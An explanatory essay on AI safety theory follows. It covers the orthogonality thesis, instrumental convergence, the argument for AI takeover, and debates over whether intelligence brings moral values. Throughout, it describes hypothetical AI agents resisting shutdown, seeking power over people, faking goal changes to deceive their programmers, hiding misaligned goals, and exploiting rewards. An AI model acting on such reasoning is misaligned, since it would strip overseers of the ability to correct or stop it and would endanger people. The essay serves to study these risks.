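# Whether an AI Without Human Values Would Spare People, and Whether Emotion Can Convey Values

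## What would it mean for an AI to be hostile, indifferent or friendly?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. One of its older questions is how a capable AI system, acting on its own, would treat people if it did not share their values. Researchers who take the danger seriously mostly fear a system that pursues its own goal and disregards people unless they get in the way, rather than the machine that hates its makers often seen in films. Many others doubt that developers would end up with such a system, or that it would have much reason to hurt anyone. There is also a dispute about the remedy, over whether instruction alone can give a machine human values or whether emotion is also needed.

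### Agents, goals and misalignment

The question is about agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts an AI system as an agent, very roughly, if it has goals concerning the outside world, forms beliefs about that world, and does what those beliefs suggest will serve its goals. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is not much of an agent by itself. Developers turn it into one by adding software that lets it plan, carry out the plan and adjust to the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the usual additions are memory, a web browser and control of a computer. Saying that such a system "wants" something means that its choices steer towards that thing, as a chess program's choices steer towards winning, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

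A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. It can be hard for an observer to tell the two apart. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone wants to do it for its own sake, but most people do it because trouble with the tax office would make their other goals harder to achieve.

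An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several competing definitions, some about goals and some about behaviour, and points out that a system would be misaligned even if it only placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Alignment does not guarantee decent treatment for everyone either. A fully aligned system pursues human goals, which in practice means the goals of some particular humans, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the worry that nobody deserves to be trusted with the power this would give them.

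### Four attitudes to people

So the word "misaligned" leaves open what an agent would do to people. Its attitude to them matters more. One way to make the attitudes exact is to borrow the economists' utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher the more the agent prefers it. Suppose an agent's utility is

$$U = G + wH$$

where $H$ stands for how well people fare, $G$ for everything else the agent is after, and $w$ for the weight it puts on people. Today's language models contain no such formula, but the attitudes differ mainly in $w$, and a landlord who controls the heating in a flat he lets can illustrate all of them.

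Hostility is a disposition to harm people, and it has two sources. An agent might want the harm for its own sake, in which case $w$ is negative. Or it might harm people because they are opponents, who would lower $G$ if it left them alone. For example, a landlord might cut off a tenant's heating to drive her out after she reported him to the council, because he wants the complaints to stop rather than because he bears her a grudge.

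Indifference means that $w$ is zero. The indifferent landlord turns the boiler off in January because gas is expensive, without considering the woman upstairs. Her flat is as cold as it would be under the hostile landlord, so she cannot tell from the temperature which kind she has. The hostile landlord would turn the heating back on if she withdrew her complaint, whereas the indifferent one would do so if the price of gas fell or somebody else paid the bill. Telling either of them that she is freezing would achieve nothing. Indifference can also turn into hostility without any change in what the agent ultimately wants. Once the tenant reports the indifferent landlord, he has an opponent too.

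With slight concern, $w$ is positive but very small. The landlord would rather the tenant were warm, and he leaves the boiler on if that costs him pennies a day, but not if it costs him a pound. Such an agent spares people when $w$ times what they stand to lose is greater than the loss to $G$ from sparing them. In the bad case, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", the agent can achieve enough of its other goals to outweigh whatever disvalue it puts on humanity losing power. The good case depends on how little people might need. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, observed that if an extremely capable AI had vast benefits to hand out, even a tiny share would give a person a very long and very good life. He was discussing how an AI that already cared about people should divide its gifts, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI that cares only slightly.

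Full concern is the attitude of a landlord whose tenant is his daughter. He keeps the heating on and calls to ask whether anything needs fixing. In the formula, $w$ is large, and $H$ must also measure what is actually good for people, which may well be harder to get right. Bostrom, taking the word from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, called this attitude friendliness. He added that a friend who cares about you also wants to go on caring, so a friendly agent would not deliberately make itself unfriendly. The same reasoning is less comforting at $w = 0$, because an indifferent agent would have no wish to become friendly.

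### Knowing a value and being moved by it

An agent can know what people value without being moved by it. A landlord may know how cold a flat is and how miserable the tenant is, and still leave the boiler off. An agent knows what people value if it can predict what they will welcome, resent or mourn. It is moved by those values if the prediction changes what it does for the people's own sake, rather than as a means to something else. A con artist who preys on widowers knows what they long for better than most of their friends do. An agent can also care without understanding, as when a toddler who adores the cat hurts it by squeezing too hard. Bostrom connects the distinction with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that belief alone never moves anyone to act and that desire is also needed.

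An exchange that Thorstad reports shows how easily understanding a value can be confused with being motivated by it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours to have enough patients for its trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best available. It refused at once, on the ground that its aim would be to end suffering and save lives. Thorstad takes this as a sign that capable systems would not interpret their instructions as crudely as Russell's machine does. The refusal is fairly good evidence about understanding but much weaker evidence about motive, because a system that understood morality and cared nothing for it could have given the same answer, and perhaps would have had a reason to. Better evidence would come from cases where acting on the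 value means giving up something the agent wants, and the agent expects nobody to find out what it does.

It is hard to check whether a current model is hostile, indifferent or friendly because of how it is trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages. In pre-training, a neural network (a web of simple units whose connection strengths the training adjusts) works through billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict what comes next in examples that are mostly human writing, and in doing so it learns a great deal about what people care about. In post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer and, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, outputs that are correct. Neither stage writes a final goal into the system. The rewards act on what the model produces, and an answer that comes from concern for the reader can match,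 word for word, one that comes from a tendency to please the grader. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, openly aims for concern. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer "genuine care and ethical motivation" to strict rules, and they concede that any given version of the model could turn out to have harmful values.

### Where the question came from

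The fear of an indifferent machine is older than these methods. Bostrom gave the standard example in 2003, when he imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. He thought a well-meaning team of programmers could produce it by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would turn the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and would resist with all its might any attempt to change its goal. The example is useful because the goal is so trivial that nobody can suppose the machine acts out of malice.

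A few years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) made a more general case in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with harmless goals may still cause harm. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. These included self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, applied this to a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, with no particular concern for who got hurt. Omohundro compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

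In the same year, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the line that people quote most often, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. It says that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you consist of atoms which it can use for something else. He meant this fairly literally, as the passage concerns an AI with molecular nanotechnology that could rearrange matter across the solar system, and to such an AI a human body is raw material like anything else. He later told the economist Bryan Caplan that, for a paperclip maximiser, leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan (2016), who argued the other side, agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

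These writers were thinking of machines with nothing human in their origins. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that even a space alien would probably have some familiar motives, such as getting food, avoiding injury or protecting offspring, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. He thought a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than a human-like set of values. Developers have since started instead from a huge amount of human writing. People still disagree about whether this undermines the older worry.

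### The argument for catastrophe

The argument that grew out of this work has several versions. One of the best known is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Thorstad summarizes it as six claims about what will happen by 2070. First, it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some misaligned agents will seek power over people. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, found several accounts of this kind still in use in the literature, including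 one by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in which people lose control because an AI is misaligned and tends to preserve itself.

Suppose, then, that somebody does build a capable and independent agent. The rest of the argument comes down to four premises.

1. Intelligence does not guarantee human values. Intelligence in this argument means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any amount of it can go with more or less any final goal. In the words of Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". Developers have to put them there, and it is hard to be confident before release that they have succeeded.

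2. Most goals reward power. Survival, resources and freedom from interference help with almost anything an agent might want, a claim that goes by the name of instrumental convergence. An agent with unintended goals therefore has reason to seek power, whatever those goals happen to be.

3. An agent with power and no concern for people harms them. Tarsney distinguishes three ways in which this could happen. Humanity's loss of power could itself be the catastrophe. The agent could go on to achieve its final goal, and in doing so use up what people need to live. Or the surest route to power could involve killing or enslaving people so that they can never threaten it.

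4. Nothing else restrains it. Where two agents of very different ability want incompatible things, as Everitt and colleagues put it, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. By the time people recognise the danger they can no longer switch the agent off or outmatch it, and they have nothing to offer that it could not simply take.

Given all four, misaligned AI systems take over. They gain effectively all power over human affairs, and people either die or permanently lose control of their future.

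## Does greater intelligence bring moral or human values with it?

Many people expect greater intelligence to bring moral values with it. They reason that a machine clever enough to turn the planet into paperclips would also be clever enough to see that doing so isn't worthwhile. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a better-performing system is also safer and more moral. A commenter on the essay *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* recalls that a similar view was surprisingly popular in early debates about advanced AI. People thought smarter AI would have to be good because it could work out what is right and what its makers had intended. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which is the first premise of the argument for catastrophe.

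### What the thesis claims

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents a mind that could in principle exist. A mind could want to calculate the decimals of pi forever whether it was brilliant or dull. He uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, distinct from "rationality", which some philosophers use for something richer. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is an imaginary man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is wholly indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner.

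The thesis has exceptions, which is why Bostrom says "more or less". A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a step-by-step defence of the thesis, Armstrong grants that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. Others are so complex that the agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down, or twenty years to check what they were. He excludes these goals and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

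Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal a mind could work towards, some possible agent has it as a final goal. This excludes goals nobody could work towards, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special complication and suffers no handicap. For example, a paperclip maximiser wouldn't need a blind spot to stop it noticing how pointless paperclips are. This matters in practice because people could probably outwit a mind that had to be partly broken to want paperclips.

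### Possible, buildable and likely minds

Someone who cites the thesis may have any of these claims in mind:

- Possibility: for almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal, there could be a mind that has both.
- Buildability: if people can build highly capable AI at all, they can build it with almost any final goal.
- Independence: among the minds that developers are likely to build, intelligence and goals are unrelated, so learning how capable a system is tells you nothing about what it wants.

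Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He adds in a footnote that this doesn't mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects people. Armstrong also argues that such combinations are possible and, less confidently, that agents with them could be built. Neither argues that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, though the name "orthogonality thesis" can be read that way because statisticians often call uncorrelated quantities orthogonal.

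The argument for catastrophe requires buildability, at least for some dangerous goals, because a logically possible mind threatens nobody if no developer could ever produce it, even by accident. The argument doesn't require independence. Even if more capable systems tended to be kinder, a single capable exception might be enough for catastrophe, if the other premises hold. Independence also wouldn't make catastrophe likely, since intelligence and goals would be unrelated if developers gave every system the same decent goals, whatever its intelligence.

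The argument must show not only that developers could build a capable agent whose goals leave people out, but also that there is a serious chance they will. Thorstad objects that we can't simply assume this, given how much moral understanding language models show. Tarsney takes the thesis to be a weaker claim, that training a system to be very good at reasoning from ends to means doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good, or dislike power. Yudkowsky concludes that it is possible to build a nice AI, but also possible to fail, in which case the AI won't decide to be nice of its own accord.

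### Why knowing might not lead to caring

If Hume is right that belief alone moves nobody, greater intelligence would not by itself make an agent good, because no amount of learning about what is good would supply the desire to pursue it. In Yudkowsky's example, you can find out that the sun is shining by looking through the window, but to conclude that you ought to go outside, you also need a judgement, such as that it is better to be warm than cold. A paperclip maximiser never has to make that kind of judgement. It only needs to know how many paperclips each plan would produce, which is a question of fact. It would take a person apart for raw material without considering what the person's life is worth.

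Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true without it. He offers three possibilities, none of which is evidence that the thesis is true. Some beliefs might motivate an agent by themselves, but its standing desires might be strong enough to override them. An agent might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or someone might be able to build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing much like a human belief or desire.

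Another argument rests on the number of possible minds. If a mind's design takes a million bits to write down, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible designs, and anyone who says that none of them wants paperclips has to be right about every one. Yudkowsky admits that the argument is very generic, since it would work for almost any property. It helps correct the habit of thinking of "AI" as one unfamiliar kind of person, but does little more.

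His argument from payment is better. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they wouldn't forget to eat or do research along the way. *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk, makes the same point with tiny titanium cubes. A person who has to sell cubes to feed a family doesn't give up because cubes are boring. If the mental machinery that works out how to produce cubes were connected directly to the choice of actions, the result would be a mind that makes cubes for their own sake. It might get top marks in an ethics exam and predict exactly which jokes will make you laugh, without either kind of knowledge affecting what it does.

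An opponent can object to the step where the machinery is connected up. The person selling cubes brings curiosity, pride and fear of hunger to the job, and it is an assumption that the skill would survive without them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this assumption because knowledge and values evolved together in living things. Yudkowsky answers at least part of this objection. Someone who says that a paperclip maximiser would fall behind for lack of curiosity believes that studying electromagnetism, for example, would lead to more paperclips in the long run. A capable maximiser would know that too, and would study electromagnetism. This answer works for any trait whose usefulness the agent can foresee, but less well for traits that a mind might need before it can foresee anything.

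### From possible minds to buildable ones

Armstrong tries to argue in stages from what is possible to what could be built. He begins with AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal it is given and, in theory, does so about as well as any agent could. No computer could run it, and the versions that a computer could run need enormous amounts of processing power. But its construction doesn't depend on what the reward is for, so the thesis is plainly true of these ideal agents.

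Next he imagines asking a super-agent of this sort to design a smaller agent that could exist in the real world and would pursue some goal $G$. The super-agent would produce the best design that physics allows. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must claim that for some $G$ even this designer must fail, and so must a highly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years to work. He calls these extraordinarily strong claims.

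These claims are strong, but the thought experiment doesn't quite refute them. There is surely a best real-world pursuer of $G$, but it doesn't follow that this agent is very intelligent. Someone who believes that finite minds need certain values to think well would expect the super-agent to try its hardest and produce something mediocre. The argument does shift the burden of proof to that person, who now has to name the values and explain why thinking well depends on them.

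Armstrong then turns to AI of roughly human ability that people could build. In some designs, a programmer writes in a utility function for the machine to maximise, so changing the goal just means replacing the function. Neural networks have no separate function to replace, so he looks for arguments that don't rely on one. Humans have had an enormous range of motives, and his examples include saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". If people can build a human-level AI, they can presumably build one with any goal that some human has had.

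To extend his argument beyond human goals, Armstrong notes that most people would do almost anything at gunpoint, and that the threat doesn't make them less capable. He proposes building a similar threat into the machine. A simple component measures progress towards $G$ and punishes the rest of the system when progress stalls. If the rest is intelligent and motivated to avoid punishment, the whole system will pursue whatever the component can measure. The need for a measurable goal matters more than Armstrong acknowledges. Paperclips are easier to measure than human flourishing, so this design makes trivial goals easier to build in than humane ones.

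He thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superhuman AI. People would reach superhuman AI through some process, such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might not be able to produce AIs with every possible goal. He describes two ways the thesis could fail. Under "incompleteness", large categories of goals are out of reach. Under "convergence", all superintelligences that descend from human designs end up with one of a small set of goals. People who say that a superintelligence would be moral usually have convergence in mind, and he finds it very unlikely. Designers who want $G$ would resist any drift away from $G$, since a machine with other goals would be no use to them. Convergence would have to happen despite their resistance, even if they saw it coming. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started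 feeding the hungry.

His other argument against convergence uses an oracle, a superintelligence that does nothing but answer questions accurately. A human-level AI with the goal $G$ could ask the oracle which of its options would best achieve $G$, then take that option. Together, the two would form a superintelligent agent with the goal $G$. So anyone who denies the thesis must either deny that people could ever build an oracle or explain why nobody could use one this way. Language models are a partial test of this argument, because developers can direct one at a huge variety of tasks, although current models refuse some.

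Armstrong concedes that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness than against convergence, and that they make buildability more likely without proving it. That seems about right. The arguments count strongly against the idea that intelligence makes minds good whatever their designers do, but less so against the idea that some goals are much harder to build into a mind than others.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning halfway through?

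Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom meant it but reject the argument for catastrophe. They reconstruct the argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, the sort humans have, at a much higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without reconsidering the goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

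A single meaning of intelligence may not work for both. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Even a person brought up to count grains of sand might decide to do something else. If intelligence means general intelligence, a mind that far exceeds humans in everything should be able to do the same. Instrumental intelligence raises a different problem. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is superhuman at the game but endangers nobody, because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. But a system that can reason that far beyond the game should be able to reason a little further. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo+++ that works out that killing everybody would raise its chances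 of winning. They ask why it should never occur to such a system that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. If a paperclip maximiser considered devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and would nearly always decide not to switch. A kind agent would stay kind for the same reason, as in Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to murder people.

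On the thoughts that never occur to AlphaGo+++, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent mind can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to conclude that it is true. AlphaGo+++ can likewise consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false and the machine rightly rejects it. If "bad" means something else, such as breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can see that the claim is true but has no reason to care.

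Häggström has the stronger argument on the main point. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary separates thoughts that are relevant to winning from thoughts that would matter only to someone who already cared about something besides winning. An agent can look beyond the board for ways to win without any new motive, but it would need one to give up winning.

His reply assumes that the agent has a single final goal and knows what it is. He grants that people mostly don't, and that they try out one purpose after another until something fits, but he treats this as a human confusion that a superintelligence would be free of. That is less certain, because training doesn't write a final goal into a language model. An agent that grew out of one might start with a jumble of half-formed aims, which it could revise on reflection much as a person does. Müller and Cannon's objection is a serious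 one for such agents, but it doesn't show that their revisions would favour people.

### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser, being so intelligent, couldn't see that other things are worth more. Häggström answered that a machine which did so had never had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal must have been something like making paperclips until something worthier turned up. He has since admitted that this is a bit circular, because it assumes that a mind can keep a goal like paperclips however much it learns, which moral realists can deny.

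Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Häggström points out that realism can't make a superintelligence good unless two further conditions hold. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the moral truths, and knowing them must be enough to make it act on them. Philosophers use the term "internalism" for this link between moral judgement and motive. If internalism is false, a superintelligence may learn the moral truths as you might learn the rules of a sport you have no wish to play. Häggström calls the combination of realism and the two conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but he doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

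Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of the specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. A survey can't settle whether either view is true. Because each is respectable on its own, though, it is easy to overrate the combination. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

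Dung then argues that even the strongest internalism wouldn't help. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor's statement "I ought to keep my promise" is a sincere moral judgement. On one account, the professor is using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call obligatory. A superintelligence could likewise state that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips without hesitation. The internalist has to conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

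This kind of internalism is a view about which states of mind count as moral judgements, not a prediction about how intelligent beings will behave. It would protect people only if a mind couldn't become highly intelligent without making genuine moral judgements and having the motives that come with them, which is the point in dispute. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that even if moral facts move everyone who fully understands them, an agent might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. Some philosophers think that faculty is feeling.

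Even if all of these claims are true, most humans might not want a machine with perfect moral values, because their safety would depend on what morality requires. If only pleasure and suffering count morally, a superintelligence moved by that truth might convert all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström recalls that Bostrom discussed this case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

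### An agent that rewrites its own goals

Häggström's paperclip maximiser does have one good reason to change its goal, which is that another agent might reward it with paperclips for doing so. For example, a stronger AI that can read its code might order it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

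Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, build a general objection out of cases like this one. Their rule is that a rational agent with utility function $U_1$ should switch to another, $U_2$, if and only if the switch scores better by $U_1$ itself:

$$E[U_1 \mid \text{switch to } U_2] > E[U_1 \mid \text{keep } U_1]$$

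Here $E$ is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Usually an agent that stops wanting something gets less of it, so the inequality fails. It can hold if other agents can see the new goal and treat the agent better because of it.

They illustrate this with a story. A machine that wants only paperclips reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would correctly guess that it would break the promise once it had nothing left to fear. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. Later it gives a third each to paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check this. By the time it can overpower everyone, it no longer wants to.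 In the formula $U = G + wH$, the machine has raised $w$, the weight on people, from zero to a substantial value for the sake of $G$.

Miller and colleagues use the story to separate two versions of the orthogonality thesis. On the strong version, more or less any final goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence in any environment. On the weak version, they are compatible in at least one environment. The paperclip machine is a counterexample to the strong version, because growing more intelligent leads it to drop its original goal. The weak version still holds, because an agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment has nobody it needs to reassure and can keep its goal of making paperclips forever.

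An agent with a few powerful rivals would probably change its goals somewhat. Among many evenly matched rivals struggling to survive, it might have to give up nearly all of them. Suppose each agent devotes a fraction $p$ of its utility function to being the sort of partner others want to deal with, and agents with a higher $p$ win more resources. If a slight disadvantage is fatal, competition pushes $p$ towards 1 unless the agents can agree on a limit. They end up with almost the same goals, and most care little about what they originally wanted. Competition drives this convergence, not moral insight, and people would benefit only if their opinion of the agents mattered.

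An agent that rewrites its goals can also end up working against its original one. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. By their current goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change looked like an improvement by the goal it had at the time. An agent that began with real concern for people could lose it in the same way, unless it had bound its later selves to its first goal.

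The happier story shows at most that an agent might come to care about people while it still has to deal with them. The programmers in it are safe because they could still turn the machine off and could see that its goals had really changed. Miller and colleagues note that the machine would have served its original goal even better by faking the change. Thorstad observes that even current AI systems remain difficult to interpret, and that a system with misaligned goals may have reason to hide them. The argument for catastrophe also concerns an agent that nobody can restrain any longer, and in that environment the orthogonality thesis holds in full.

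### How likely is any particular goal?

The thesis would be true whether nearly all the capable systems developers built were kind or nearly all were indifferent, so it can't be used to predict which to expect. Its defenders accept this. The If Anyone Builds It page states that the thesis has no bearing on how easy it is to create an AI with one goal or another. It then claims, on separate grounds, that the usual method of training neural networks most readily produces preferences that are complex, weird and unintended.

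Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that Bostrom's phrase "could in principle" leaves open how likely each pairing of intelligence and goal is. There may be a possible mind for every pairing, but some pairings are far more natural and more likely than others. For example, animals with brains below a certain complexity tend not to be social, so they are unlikely to have the values of social animals. Creatures that can't do mathematics don't care about mathematical beauty. Taylor rejects both the idea that all minds converge on the same goals as they grow more intelligent and the idea that goals and intelligence can be cleanly separated.

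A connection between intelligence and moral values could benefit people. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to the world's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a system that becomes highly intelligent will by default be good at moral thinking too. Dung fairly replies that being good at moral thinking doesn't give a system the motive to act on it. But he also grants that a strong tendency for superintelligences to have decent goals would conflict with the spirit of the orthogonality thesis, though not with its literal claim.

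Dung's own evidence, from reinforcement learning, points the other way. In this method, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and it can become excellent at collecting almost any reward that developers choose. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever, with great skill, because this scores more than playing as intended. If a program's goal is whatever its reward measures, as Dung is inclined to say, this is fairly good evidence that intelligence in narrow tasks can be combined with very different goals. He leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of a superintelligence's abilities from just any reward.

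There may also be cases between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström suggests thinking of an agent's goal as changing over time and asking where it could settle. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and only on true morality if the Tall Order is right. In between, there might be a limited number of goals it could settle on, and developers would need to start the agent close enough to a good one. According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously a gloomier possibility of this sort, that only some goals stay stable in powerful agents that reflect on themselves and human-friendly goals are not among them.

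To estimate what an actual agent would want, we have to look at how it was made. Bostrom argued that an agent with competent designers will probably have the goal they intended, and that one made by copying a particular human brain into a computer might inherit that person's motives, though the copying could easily corrupt them. A model trained on billions of pages of human writing is a much looser copy of humanity, and arguments about possible minds can't establish how much of what people care about carries over.

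## Would most goals give an AI reason to seek power over people?

Some of what an agent will do may be easy to guess even if nobody knows its ultimate goal. Drivers have different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel. This comparison comes from *Instrumental Convergence*, part of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second premise of the argument for catastrophe is that power is similarly useful for almost any goal.

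Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis makes a claim and draws an inference from it. The claim is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He had five in mind:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal.
- Goal preservation: an agent that still wants the same thing next year is more likely to work towards it then.
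- Cognitive enhancement: an agent that thinks better makes better plans.
- Technology: better tools achieve more with the same materials.
- Resources: nearly every project needs energy, matter or money.

Bostrom thought that for software, keeping its goal might matter more than surviving. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as the others have the same goal. Tarsney suggests that most, and perhaps all, of the instrumental goals on the list are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens. Power over people is narrower. An agent could gain a lot of general power by getting better at mathematics, without making anyone worse off.

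### A small example

Imagine an agent that plans well but whose goal is a complete mystery to us. It can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, in which case it can later bring about whichever it likes of $n$ other outcomes. Suppose we draw a utility for each of the $n+1$ outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties never happen. Every outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The favourite is shutdown with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the agent stays on with probability

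$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is 2/3 when $n = 2$ and 10/11, or about 91%, when $n = 10$. The agent doesn't have to value its own survival. It usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one of the many outcomes it could prefer.

The result depends on the agent having a choice later. If staying on led to a single outcome that someone else had already chosen, the odds would be even. The example also assumes that staying on has no downside and that we have counted the outcomes sensibly. Suppose the agent has ten coloured lights and can choose which one stays lit after it shuts down. We could then count ten shutdown outcomes instead of one, and with $n = 10$ the odds would fall to even, although we wouldn't expect the lights to make the agent more willing to shut down.

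### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result about reinforcement learning. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Later rewards are discounted at a rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which presents the same theory, treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

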